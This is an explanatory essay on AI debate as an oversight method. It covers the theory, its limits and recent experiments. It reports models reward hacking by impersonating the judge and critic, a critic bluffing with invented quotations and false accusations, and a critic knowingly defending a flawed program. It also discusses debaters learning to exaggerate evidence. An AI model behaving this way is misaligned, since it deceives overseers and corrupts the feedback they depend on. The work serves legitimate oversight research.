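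Debate no longer saves the judge work if the conclusion requires every subclaim to be true. With two rounds and an AND of 99 subclaims in each, the judge would need more than 29,000 debates to reach the same 95 percent, so checking all 9,801 final claims would take less effort.

A low ρ in each round isn't enough either. In the obfuscated argument built from "A" and "A implies F," each split needs both claims to be true, so its ρ is only 2 and every split would pass a limit of 4. But after ten rounds, a debate would reach the single false claim only once in 1,024 tries. The judge also has to limit ρ^d, which determines how many debates are necessary.

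The same problem affects ordinary step-by-step calculations. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the claim that a calculation is correct can always be split into two claims, one for each half of the calculation. With a million steps, it takes about 20 such splits to reach a single step, so ρ^d is 2^20, or about a million. The debate is then no more likely to find a single mistake than someone who picks a step at random.

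### What an honest arguer can rely on

An honest Alice with a correct answer wins every debate, whatever Bob does, if she meets two conditions:

- She can split each claim that comes up so that the true answers to its subclaims pass the sensitivity test.
- She can answer all of those subclaims correctly.

Her work in each debate grows with the number of rounds times the number of subclaims per round, rather than with the size of the full argument.

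Bob's guarantee holds for every false answer and every strategy Alice might use, and his method is always the same. Repeating the debate makes his chance of winning as high as the judge likes. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy* for both of them, meaning it is the best choice no matter what the other does. Prover-estimator debate lacks this property because Bob's winning strategy there depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier and more stable to train.

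This changes if Alice has a true claim but no stable argument for it. Suppose that 50 of the 99 papers support her and that a person directly judges the paper Bob picks. If she honestly reports 50, she loses every time. If she says 66, 16 of those answers are lies, and Bob misses them in 76 percent of single debates. Repeating the debate 11 times would catch her about 95 percent of the time, but her true claim would then lose anyway. Training with only one debate per question could teach an AI system to exaggerate its evidence for true claims.

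The guarantees also assume that whoever judges the final claim is always right. If people made random mistakes on 1 percent of final claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 47 debates about 38 percent of the time. The judge could instead tolerate some losses. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, running 150 debates and rejecting Alice only if she lost five or more would give the right result about 98 percent of the time, whether or not she was honest. But that takes about three times as many debates, and it doesn't help if Alice can steer toward questions that people reliably get wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a study of systems that learn through debate, likewise reports that unreliable feedback from the verifier can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

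### Why other protocols cannot do much better

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can accept fragile arguments without so many checks if it treats human judgment as a *black box*. In such a protocol, the debaters and the judge can ask how a person would answer a question but can't examine or predict how the person arrives at the answer.

Suppose Alice correctly says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim. Bob and the judge may inspect the papers in any way they like. Averaged over all possible sets of 17 supporting papers, a single inspection falls inside the set with probability 17/66, so there must be at least one set that their inspections hit no more often than that. If the papers in that set were unsound, the claim would be false, but Bob and the judge would notice only if they inspected one of them. With m inspections, the chance of this is at most m × 17/66.

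Each additional level of the argument makes the errors harder to find. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then m human judgments can change the probability of accepting the claim by at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false, Bob and the judge therefore need at least

m = (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

judgments between them. For 95 percent reliability with ρ = 4 and two levels, that is 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, so they need at least 15. Li and colleagues' protocol needs 47, about three times the minimum, and this ratio stays roughly the same for larger arguments.

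The proof makes assumptions that favor Bob and the judge. Bob is honest, and both of them can see the whole argument and question Alice as much as they like. But the proof covers only one way of splitting the claim, and it requires every final question to be different. If Alice can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, Bob and the judge will need fewer judgments.

The minimum also doesn't require the human judge to do all this work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other, Bob, gives the location of a mistake. For a calculation with about a million yes-or-no steps, the judge reads only 23 bits, 20 for the location and 3 for that step's result and two inputs. Debaters with limited computing power would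 have difficulty finding the mistake.

### What the black-box assumption leaves out

A checker who knows something about the pattern of human judgments may need fewer of them. Chen and colleagues' method needs only one judgment when the judgments follow a *low-degree polynomial*, a fairly simple kind of mathematical curve. Alice commits to a curve that is supposed to contain all the answers, and the judge compares it with the true curve at a random point. If even one of her answers is wrong, her curve is different from the true one, and two different curves of degree 1,000 can meet at no more than 1,000 points. If the judge chooses among a million points, a false curve will therefore fail the comparison at least 99.9 percent of the time.

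A database can be converted into this form, but human judgment probably can't, because most points on the curve would not correspond to any question a person could understand. Li and colleagues think using such methods would essentially require reading the code behind human judgment, which they consider implausible. They suggest looking for a weaker assumption about human judgment that still helps, or for a way to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since their proof lets her use any strategy.

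Knowing which errors tend to occur together could also help. Suppose Alice relies on 50 of 99 papers, so ρ is 50 and a black-box checker needs at least 45 judgments for 95 percent reliability. If the 50 papers come from five laboratories, and the judge knows that each laboratory's papers are either all sound or all unsound, checking one paper from each laboratory is enough.

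## True claims that honest debaters could not defend under these rules

The sensitivity rule protects the judge from a false claim however Alice argues, but it protects Alice only if her argument has the right form. Li and colleagues guarantee that she can win with a true claim if she meets three conditions:

- She can find a way to split the claim, and each subclaim that comes up, in a reasonable amount of time.
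- She can answer every subclaim correctly.
- At each split, her conclusion could survive a few scattered errors in those answers.

Someone who is right can fail any one of these.

### Knowledge with no argument a layperson can follow

Suppose an AI system has learned to recognize skin cancer from millions of photographs with biopsy results. It classifies a mole as cancerous, and nine in ten of its past classifications like this were right. If the judge asks why, the system can point to the mole's uneven border, but plenty of harmless moles have uneven borders. The classification may instead depend on thousands of faint features that have no names. No single feature matters much, so the conclusion could be very stable. The system still loses, because it can't turn those features into subclaims that a layperson could check.

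Barnes and Christiano argued that experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write out a checkable case. They distinguish reasoning step by step from generalizing from many examples, and debate checks only step-by-step reasoning. For decisions that depend on generalizing from examples, they thought developers might have to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its data, instead of having it defend each answer in a debate.

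### Knowing the total but not the parts

An insurer has 100,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of dying next year. If the deaths are independent, the insurer can be more than 99 percent sure that between 900 and 1,100 customers will die, but it cannot tell which ones.

The insurer can't defend its forecast if the agreed decomposition has one subclaim per customer. Its best answer for each customer is "will survive," but together those answers imply that nobody will die, which contradicts the forecast. The insurer therefore loses before anyone checks a customer. Prover-estimator debate allows Bob to give probabilities, but its guarantee for an honest Alice also assumes that she can answer the subclaims.

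The insurer needs a different decomposition, perhaps one based on death rates in earlier years. A forecaster who can predict a total but has no comparable records may have no alternative.

### Long chains and claims that nothing is wrong

A long chain of reasoning fails the sensitivity test because one wrong step breaks it. Li and colleagues defend this result, arguing that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgment at each step and collapses if one judgment is wrong. That seems right for a chain of 60 judgment calls, but it is a harsh standard for a mathematical proof, where each step may be close to certain.

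Many safety claims have the same weakness, though they don't look like chains. "This program has no security holes" means that the first function has none, the second has none, and so on. "This contract has no loopholes" works the same way.

The opposite claim, that a hole exists, is much easier to defend, because someone who has found one can show the input that triggers it. A proof that no hole exists may require inspecting the whole program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem only for questions where a correct "yes" and a correct "no" both have proofs of manageable length, which excludes some questions of this kind.

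Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and a person inspects them at random without repeats. The table shows how many inspections give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flawed function, for different numbers of flawed functions.

| Flawed functions | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 2 | 7,764 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

At five minutes per function, 9,500 inspections take about 790 hours, almost as long as reading the entire program (about 830 hours). A cleverer protocol wouldn't help much, because any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs at least 9,000 judgments to be 95 percent reliable here (see the lower bound in the previous section).

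Alice may not know enough to make the claim. If flaws are independent, being 95 percent sure that all 10,000 functions are sound requires each one to have at most about a 1 in 195,000 chance of a flaw. A programmer who is 99.9 percent sure of each function should expect about ten of the 10,000 to be flawed.

### How an honest debater might comply

A coding AI can defend its program with tests, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, but the tests' overlap matters more than their number. Suppose Alice offers 100 tests, and a person has to confirm that each one checks what she says it does. If every test covers a different feature, one bad test could overturn her conclusion, so ρ is 100. If the tests overlap so much that any serious bug would make at least 30 of them fail, ρ drops to 100/30, or about 3.3.

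This works only if every serious bug would affect many tests. A saboteur would write one that doesn't, such as a back door that opens only for a particular password. Adding the essential premise that no such bug exists raises ρ by only 1, but that premise may be as hard to establish as the original claim.

Asking several people the same question, as Chen and colleagues propose, helps less with claims of this kind. Suppose a program has 20 functions, one of them flawed, and five people judge each function. A majority vote protects Alice from one careless judge, but 5 of the 100 answers are about the flawed function, so a random check still has only a 5 percent chance of picking one of them.

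Computers could check some of the long chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions divide into those that need precise reasoning, such as mathematical proofs, and those that depend on noisy evidence, such as most of empirical science. Debaters could then write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and use debate for the rest. A computer can easily check a proof with a million steps, but people would still have to agree that the formal statement captures what they wanted to know. For a large program, that means specifying exactly what it should and shouldn't do.

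Alice could also redesign her work so that she has less to defend. If only 40 of the 10,000 functions can reach customer data, a person can read all 40 in under four hours. The judge would then need good reason to believe a single premise about the design, that the other 9,960 cannot reach that data.

A debater could also make a weaker claim, such as "At most 1 percent of the functions are flawed", which takes only about 290 inspections to check at the same 95 percent level. That may be good enough if the flaws are spelling mistakes in error messages, but it is little help if they are security holes, because an attacker needs only one.

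The skin cancer system could also make the weaker claim that most of its calls like this one have been right. If biopsies confirmed 900 of 1,000 such calls, 400 of those 900 records would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 2.25. This claim might be enough for a patient deciding whether to have a biopsy. The judge would still have to check that this mole resembles the earlier ones, since a dishonest debater could choose whichever comparison makes its record look best.

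Finally, Alice could decline to answer. In the earlier example, exactly 50 of 99 papers supported her true claim, and she could win 76 percent of single debates by pretending that 66 did. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, she will bluff unless the reward for declining is more than 0.76. With a reward that high, she might also decline questions she could answer honestly, because a judge who makes mistakes would sometimes rule against her. If the judge instead runs 11 debates and rejects her after any loss, her bluff succeeds only about 5 percent of the time, so a reward of 0.1 is enough to make her decline.

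### What checkable answers cost in accuracy

Several groups have trained language models to give answers that a weaker checker can follow. These experiments don't use the debate rules, but they give some idea of how many correct answers a developer might lose by requiring answers to be checkable.

In the best-known experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school math problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge the solutions. For each problem, they randomly assigned the prover one of two roles. In one role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the other for wrong solutions that convinced it. People then had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was right.

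When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people got slower and less accurate at judging them. Training with the verifier kept the solutions about as easy to judge as at the start, but the prover solved fewer problems, a loss the researchers called a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at about 60 percent with the verifier and 80 percent without it, a loss of about a quarter of the correct answers.

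The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced provers that were inaccurate and hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a verifier can be too limited to check the work at all, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. This is a concern for AI debate, where the gap between the debaters and the judge may keep growing.

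Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learned to get the right answer, and a translator learned to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. On 1,024 math problems, the solver alone was right 57.0 percent of the time, and the solver with a translator 56.9 percent. A single model trained to do both jobs was right only 22.3 percent of the time. Kim and Lee note that this model could not reason privately before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low accuracy.

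The translator has almost no effect on accuracy because it copies the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. A judge with a refusal rule also needs to know how many of the correct answers pass the check, which accuracy doesn't measure. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to judge.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that a model can also be rewarded for clarity with little loss of accuracy. They first trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards only for correct answers. To measure how complete its written reasoning was, they removed the final answer and gave the rest to another model, with and without the original question. If the reasoning was complete, the second model should give the same answer either way. On 17 of the 40 tasks, its answers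 matched less often after training. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for complete reasoning, the reasoning became more complete and accuracy stayed about the same. But reasoning can score well on this measure while leaving out necessary steps, so the result doesn't show that a checker would catch a deliberate error.

Without such a reward, stronger models may be harder to check. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the opening parts of about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 stronger models and recorded how often the weak models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to be less helpful (correlation −0.39), and the most accurate, at 81 percent, ranked second to last in helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy at 70 percent, was the most helpful, so accuracy and helpfulness to weak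 models don't always conflict.

The tax therefore seems to depend a good deal on the training method, and recent methods have nearly eliminated it on some tasks. But all these experiments used questions with known answers, and most of the questions had fairly short solutions. None of the experiments tested whether a model could give a checkable argument for a hunch learned from millions of examples, or for the claim that a large program has no flaws.

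A model that has to prove its answers may also fail to defend a correct one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes *self-proving models*, which try to prove each answer to a fixed checking program. The program must reject false answers from any prover. But the model is guaranteed to prove its correct answers only on average over many questions, so the program may reject a correct answer to the question a user cares about.

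### When neither side can pass

If Alice argues that a program is safe and fails the sensitivity test, the judge hasn't learned that the program is unsafe. The judge could then run a second debate in which Bob defends "unsafe" under the same rule. If Bob passes after Alice failed, the judge has good reason to accept "unsafe".

With a large program, Alice may well fail to show that all 10,000 functions are sound, and Bob may well fail to find a flaw. The judge still has to decide whether to use the program.

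When both sides fail, the result can be informative if one side was more likely to succeed than the other. Suppose that 80 percent of such programs are safe, that an honest Alice can make an acceptable case for 20 percent of the safe ones, and that Bob can find a hole in 60 percent of the unsafe ones. If false arguments almost never pass, then out of 1,000 programs, both sides fail on 640 safe ones and 80 unsafe ones, so about 89 percent of these programs are safe. A judge who thinks accepting an unsafe program is as bad as refusing a safe one should use the program, but a judge who thinks it is ten times as bad needs a 91 percent chance of safety and should refuse.

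If Bob finds only 10 percent of the holes, both sides fail on 180 unsafe programs, and the probability drops to 78 percent. Developers can estimate his success rate by planting holes and counting how many he finds, although a capable saboteur may hide holes better than they do.

The judge may also have choices besides yes and no, such as letting the program run for a month without access to customer data. That option requires a much weaker claim about the program's safety.

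Training is harder, because the judge has to reward somebody or nobody:

- If Bob wins whenever both sides fail, he has little reason to look for holes in a program that Alice can't defend. Alice also earns no more for a sound program than for a flawed one.
- If Alice wins, she profits from hiding flaws where Bob can't find them.
- If neither earns anything, neither gains by lying once the debate is deadlocked. But a debater who is about to lose would gain by creating a deadlock, and the developers learn nothing about which answer was right.

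Developers can at least find out how common the problem is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in prover-estimator debate, Alice's average reward shows whether training has worked. If the debaters can't answer the subclaims or can't find stable arguments, her average falls below a level that developers can calculate in advance. Developers would then know not to rely on her answers to questions of that kind, even though many of those answers might be correct.

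## What models do when trained or tested under such rules

Training rewards work as planned only if the judge applies its rules properly and the debaters respond as expected. Several recent experiments with language models show how both can go wrong. None of those below used Li and colleagues' sensitivity rule, but two gave their judges written instructions with simpler rules for refusing credit.

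### Refusal rules in judges' instructions

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one AI debater, Alice, solved math problems and another, Bob, criticized her solutions. The judge's instructions let Alice use standard undergraduate facts without proof. If she relied on an advanced result without proving it, the judge had to mark her solution incorrect, since she might be citing a theorem that doesn't exist. This rule puts the burden of proof on Alice, and it will reject some correct answers that rely on real theorems.

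In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had models debate computer programs. One model (the proposer) wrote and defended a program, and another (the critic) agreed or disagreed that it was correct. The burden of proof was on the critic rather than the proposer. To reject the program, the judge needed "a concrete failing input with a traced wrong output". A general argument that the code looked fragile was not enough, and a judge in doubt was supposed to lean toward accepting.

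Neither experiment isolates the effect of its rule. Kenton and colleagues kept the theorem rule in every version of the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues removed their standard of proof only together with the instructions to work through an example, distrust the proposer's self-defense, and lean toward accepting when in doubt.

They scored judges from 0 to 1 with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect answers. For a mid-sized Qwen model, removing all four instructions raised the score from 0.69 to 0.77 with only a proposer, and made no clear difference when there was also a critic. After the same change, gpt-oss-20B's score in debates fell from 0.79 to 0.73. Some of that drop may have come from formatting, because the share of verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99 percent to 87 percent.

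The Qwen judge's mistakes suggest that a demand for concrete evidence can backfire, because a judge that needs a failing example to reject a program may invent one. In one debate, both debaters argued that a program was correct, and it passed all ten hidden tests. The judge rejected it anyway, on the grounds that it would overwrite the wrong item in a list whenever it reached the start of a row. The line just above the one the judge cited prevents that.

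### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, in which one model learns from the scores another model, the judge, gives it. The usual problem is *reward hacking*, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained to play both Alice and Bob on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, it solved about 67 percent of the test problems. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

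The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes that called her final answer correct, and Bob's was the remaining share, apart from penalties for breaking format or length rules. Both could reason privately before writing. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

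| Training method | Alice's peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and it is based on four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one with true answers. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when she trained with a critic, but without one it declined after the peak even as her rewards kept rising. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

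When Alice was trained without Bob, her solutions began to include made-up comments from the judge or from Bob. In one, she wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and predicted an easy win, and the judge accepted her wrong answer. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of her solutions contained this kind of impersonation. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The rule against unproved theorems was in force throughout, so it did not prevent reward hacking by itself, though nobody knows how much worse the hacking would have been without it.

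Kenton and colleagues also tried telling Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Alice did so at first but soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to what it reached without the instruction. This is a fairly mild test, because an instruction is probably easier to train away than a learned deceptive habit.

### What critics learned to do

Bob found some real flaws. In one problem, Alice minimized an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lowest conceivable value. Bob replied that it couldn't, because the equation, which had to have three positive solutions, would then have only one real solution. The judge worked through the equation and agreed. Bob also learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, and this often convinced the judge.

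Bob's other main tactic was to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This rarely won him a majority of the eight votes, but even one vote earned him 0.125, while he could expect close to nothing for conceding when Alice's solution was correct. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

After training, Bob behaved the same way whether his instructions called him an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions or told him to make the strongest possible case against Alice.

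Bob behaved much worse before a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the question, and wrote in bold and capital letters.

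When Alice could reply to Bob, the weaker judge's verdicts stayed more accurate during training, and Alice's first answers became nearly as accurate as those from ordinary debates with the stronger judge. Her replies were not entirely honest arguments either, since she also learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob. With the stronger judge, letting her reply brought no further improvement.

In early experiments without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won almost every debate, because even the stronger judge favored long critiques. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward for exceeding the limit. Training remained stable under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

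A word limit addresses the imbalance Philip Morris exploited, where raising a doubt takes less work than answering it. But it also restricts honest critics, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, are less troubled by a dishonest Bob. Developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob is free to lie as long as his attacks improve her answers. They compare him to a defense attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Still, they call his bluster a pressing limitation, partly because the word limit needed to contain it could also stop him from explaining real flaws. One remedy they suggest for future work is adding rules to the judge's instructions.

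A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss gives some support to both views. It used easier competition problems, with a Qwen model as both debaters and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Alice's counterpart became more accurate with a critic than without one, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious attacks, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when nobody could reply. The solutions kept improving even as the verdicts got worse. That improvement would not help anyone who relies on the verdict itself, for instance to decide whether to deploy a piece of code.

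An honest critic may also have trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic, Bob, separately on solutions from a fixed model, using the true answers. Bob learned to assess solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdict was too hard to change.

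### Forcing solutions into small steps

To help judges who can trust only what they can check, Kenton and colleagues told Alice, in a setup without a critic, to present her solution as numbered steps with a character limit for each. They penalized her when she didn't. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster.

They speculate that keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics. Short steps did not stop Alice from fooling the judge. The judge still read the whole solution and formed an overall impression instead of ruling on a single piece, so this does not test the debate protocols that use decomposition.

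Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster when it had to choose the better of two solutions. Early debate experiments that allowed draws, or that used a critic that did not learn along with Alice, did no better than training without a critic. The result for draws suggests that when neither side can prove its case, rewarding neither may give both debaters too little to learn from.

Guan and Hou's prover-estimator experiments, where models settled into degenerate strategies, show that a formal guarantee doesn't prevent bad play either.

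### Judges who repeat an objection instead of checking it

An objection helps only if the judge tests it. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from examples of colored grids. The debaters did not learn from the results, so the experiment measures only how well judges decide.

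Debate clearly improved the judge's score for three of the five pairs of models and made no detectable difference for the other two. To find out why, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by running through the code on an example. The table gives the improvement, in hundredths of a macro-F1 point, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

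| Debaters / judge | Task | Improvement with debate | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

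The last two judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say that these judges treated the critic's view as testimony to summarize. They acted like a juror choosing between two experts who disagree, while the other three judges kept looking at the evidence.

One gpt-oss debate shows that a good objection can fail to persuade such a judge. The critic pointed out that the program would fail on input 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic wrongly said that the program would print 0, when it actually prints 4, but anyone who tried the input would have seen that the program was wrong. The judge instead produced a table listing a special case for 0, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

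A judge that does its own checking can catch an error even when the critic won't admit it. In one Qwen debate, a program had to build a tree-shaped diagram whose branches added up to a requested total, and to answer "No" when that was impossible. After declaring the program correct, the critic noticed in its reasoning that the test for impossible totals was too lenient, but it decided to keep defending the program because its instructions forbade it to change position. The judge tried a diagram with three points and a requested total of 3, found that the program would produce a total of 5, and rejected the program. Without a critic, the same judge had tried only the examples in the problem and one trivial case, and had accepted the program.

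The two groups differ in the critic's ability as well as in checking. For the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while for the other two it was about equally good. Five pairs are too few to tell which difference mattered more. No person confirmed the reviewer's ratings, though a fall from 82 to 31 percent is probably too large to be the result of errors in those ratings.

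These critics were also far more honest than Bob. They wrongly objected to a correct answer in at most 2 percent of puzzle debates and in 3 to 11 percent of programming debates. They missed a real flaw more often than they invented one. Nobody had trained them to win, and the instructions for the programming debates told the critic that it would lose if it objected to a program the judge found correct.

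Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the three pairs that improved, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A judge could allow only one objection and lose very little, at least when debaters aren't learning from the outcome.

### People and AI systems as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with weaker AI models on little-known facts about science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Each of the 507 human participants took part in only one of five experiments, and the researchers made sure that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

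| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, the improvements for people in debates and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the decline for Gemma. Debate could therefore help or mislead an AI judge, depending on the model.

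The title overstates the contrast, though. Most of the AI judges in the table already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than people who began below 50 percent. Some AI judges improved when the researchers instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 50 to 60 percent.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 after questioning two GPT-4o debaters, who could cite reference sources. Over 448 debates, the share of correct judgments rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. In another 448 sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs did better than the human judges,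 with 78.5 percent of their judgments correct after debates. AI judges without such roles were right 69.8 percent of the time.

Using several judges can also help, but it matters how they combine their views. Independent votes avoid the pressure to conform that arises in discussion. In Carro and colleagues' human groups, a confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3 percent of the time after the debate, up from 45.8 percent before, and discussion afterward did not significantly improve accuracy. In three-member panels made up of copies of one AI model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8 percent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time.

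### What an objection should have to show

Requiring proof from only one side tends to help the other. Suppose Alice proposes a solution and Bob argues that it is wrong. If only Alice has to prove her case, Bob gains, because any solution short enough to read leaves something out and he can always object to a missing step. If the burden is on Bob alone, Alice gains whenever her mistake is hard to find. If the judge doesn't check anything, whoever sounds more convincing gains.

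The most useful objections in these experiments gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that makes a program fail or a value that an equation rules out. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for such checks rather than for disagreeing in general. For each objection, a judge could require the critic to identify a particular step or input, say what goes wrong there, and explain why that changes the final answer. The last requirement would rule out most of Bob's quibbles about wording.

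A complaint that a step is missing needs different treatment, because the step may be true. The judge can ask Alice to supply the step and then let Bob challenge what she writes. Invented quotations are the easiest to handle, since a simple program can search Alice's solution for the quoted words before the judge reads the objection.

The test must also be sound. An automated review by Elasky and colleagues found faults in 57 percent of 1,140 problems from a popular programming benchmark. Under one problem's instructions, both the first and last dates counted, so January 1 to January 10 should have given ten dates, but the official test required nine. A critic could truthfully warn that a correct program would fail that test.

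Bob also needs a reason to concede. Suppose he scores 1 if his objection succeeds, 0 if he concedes and −0.5 if the objection fails. Objecting then has a higher expected score than conceding only if its chance of success is above one in three, so he would drop a quibble that succeeds one time in eight. But if he is 60 percent sure of a real flaw and the judge recognizes only half of all real flaws, his chance is 30 percent and he will concede then too. The penalty works well only with a judge who reliably checks what Bob points to.

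Even a careful judge can't make Bob name a flaw he is unable to find. The problems in these experiments were shorter than the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, where an honest critic may have no failing input to offer. Under Li and colleagues' rule, that critic could still object that a few errors would overturn Alice's conclusion.
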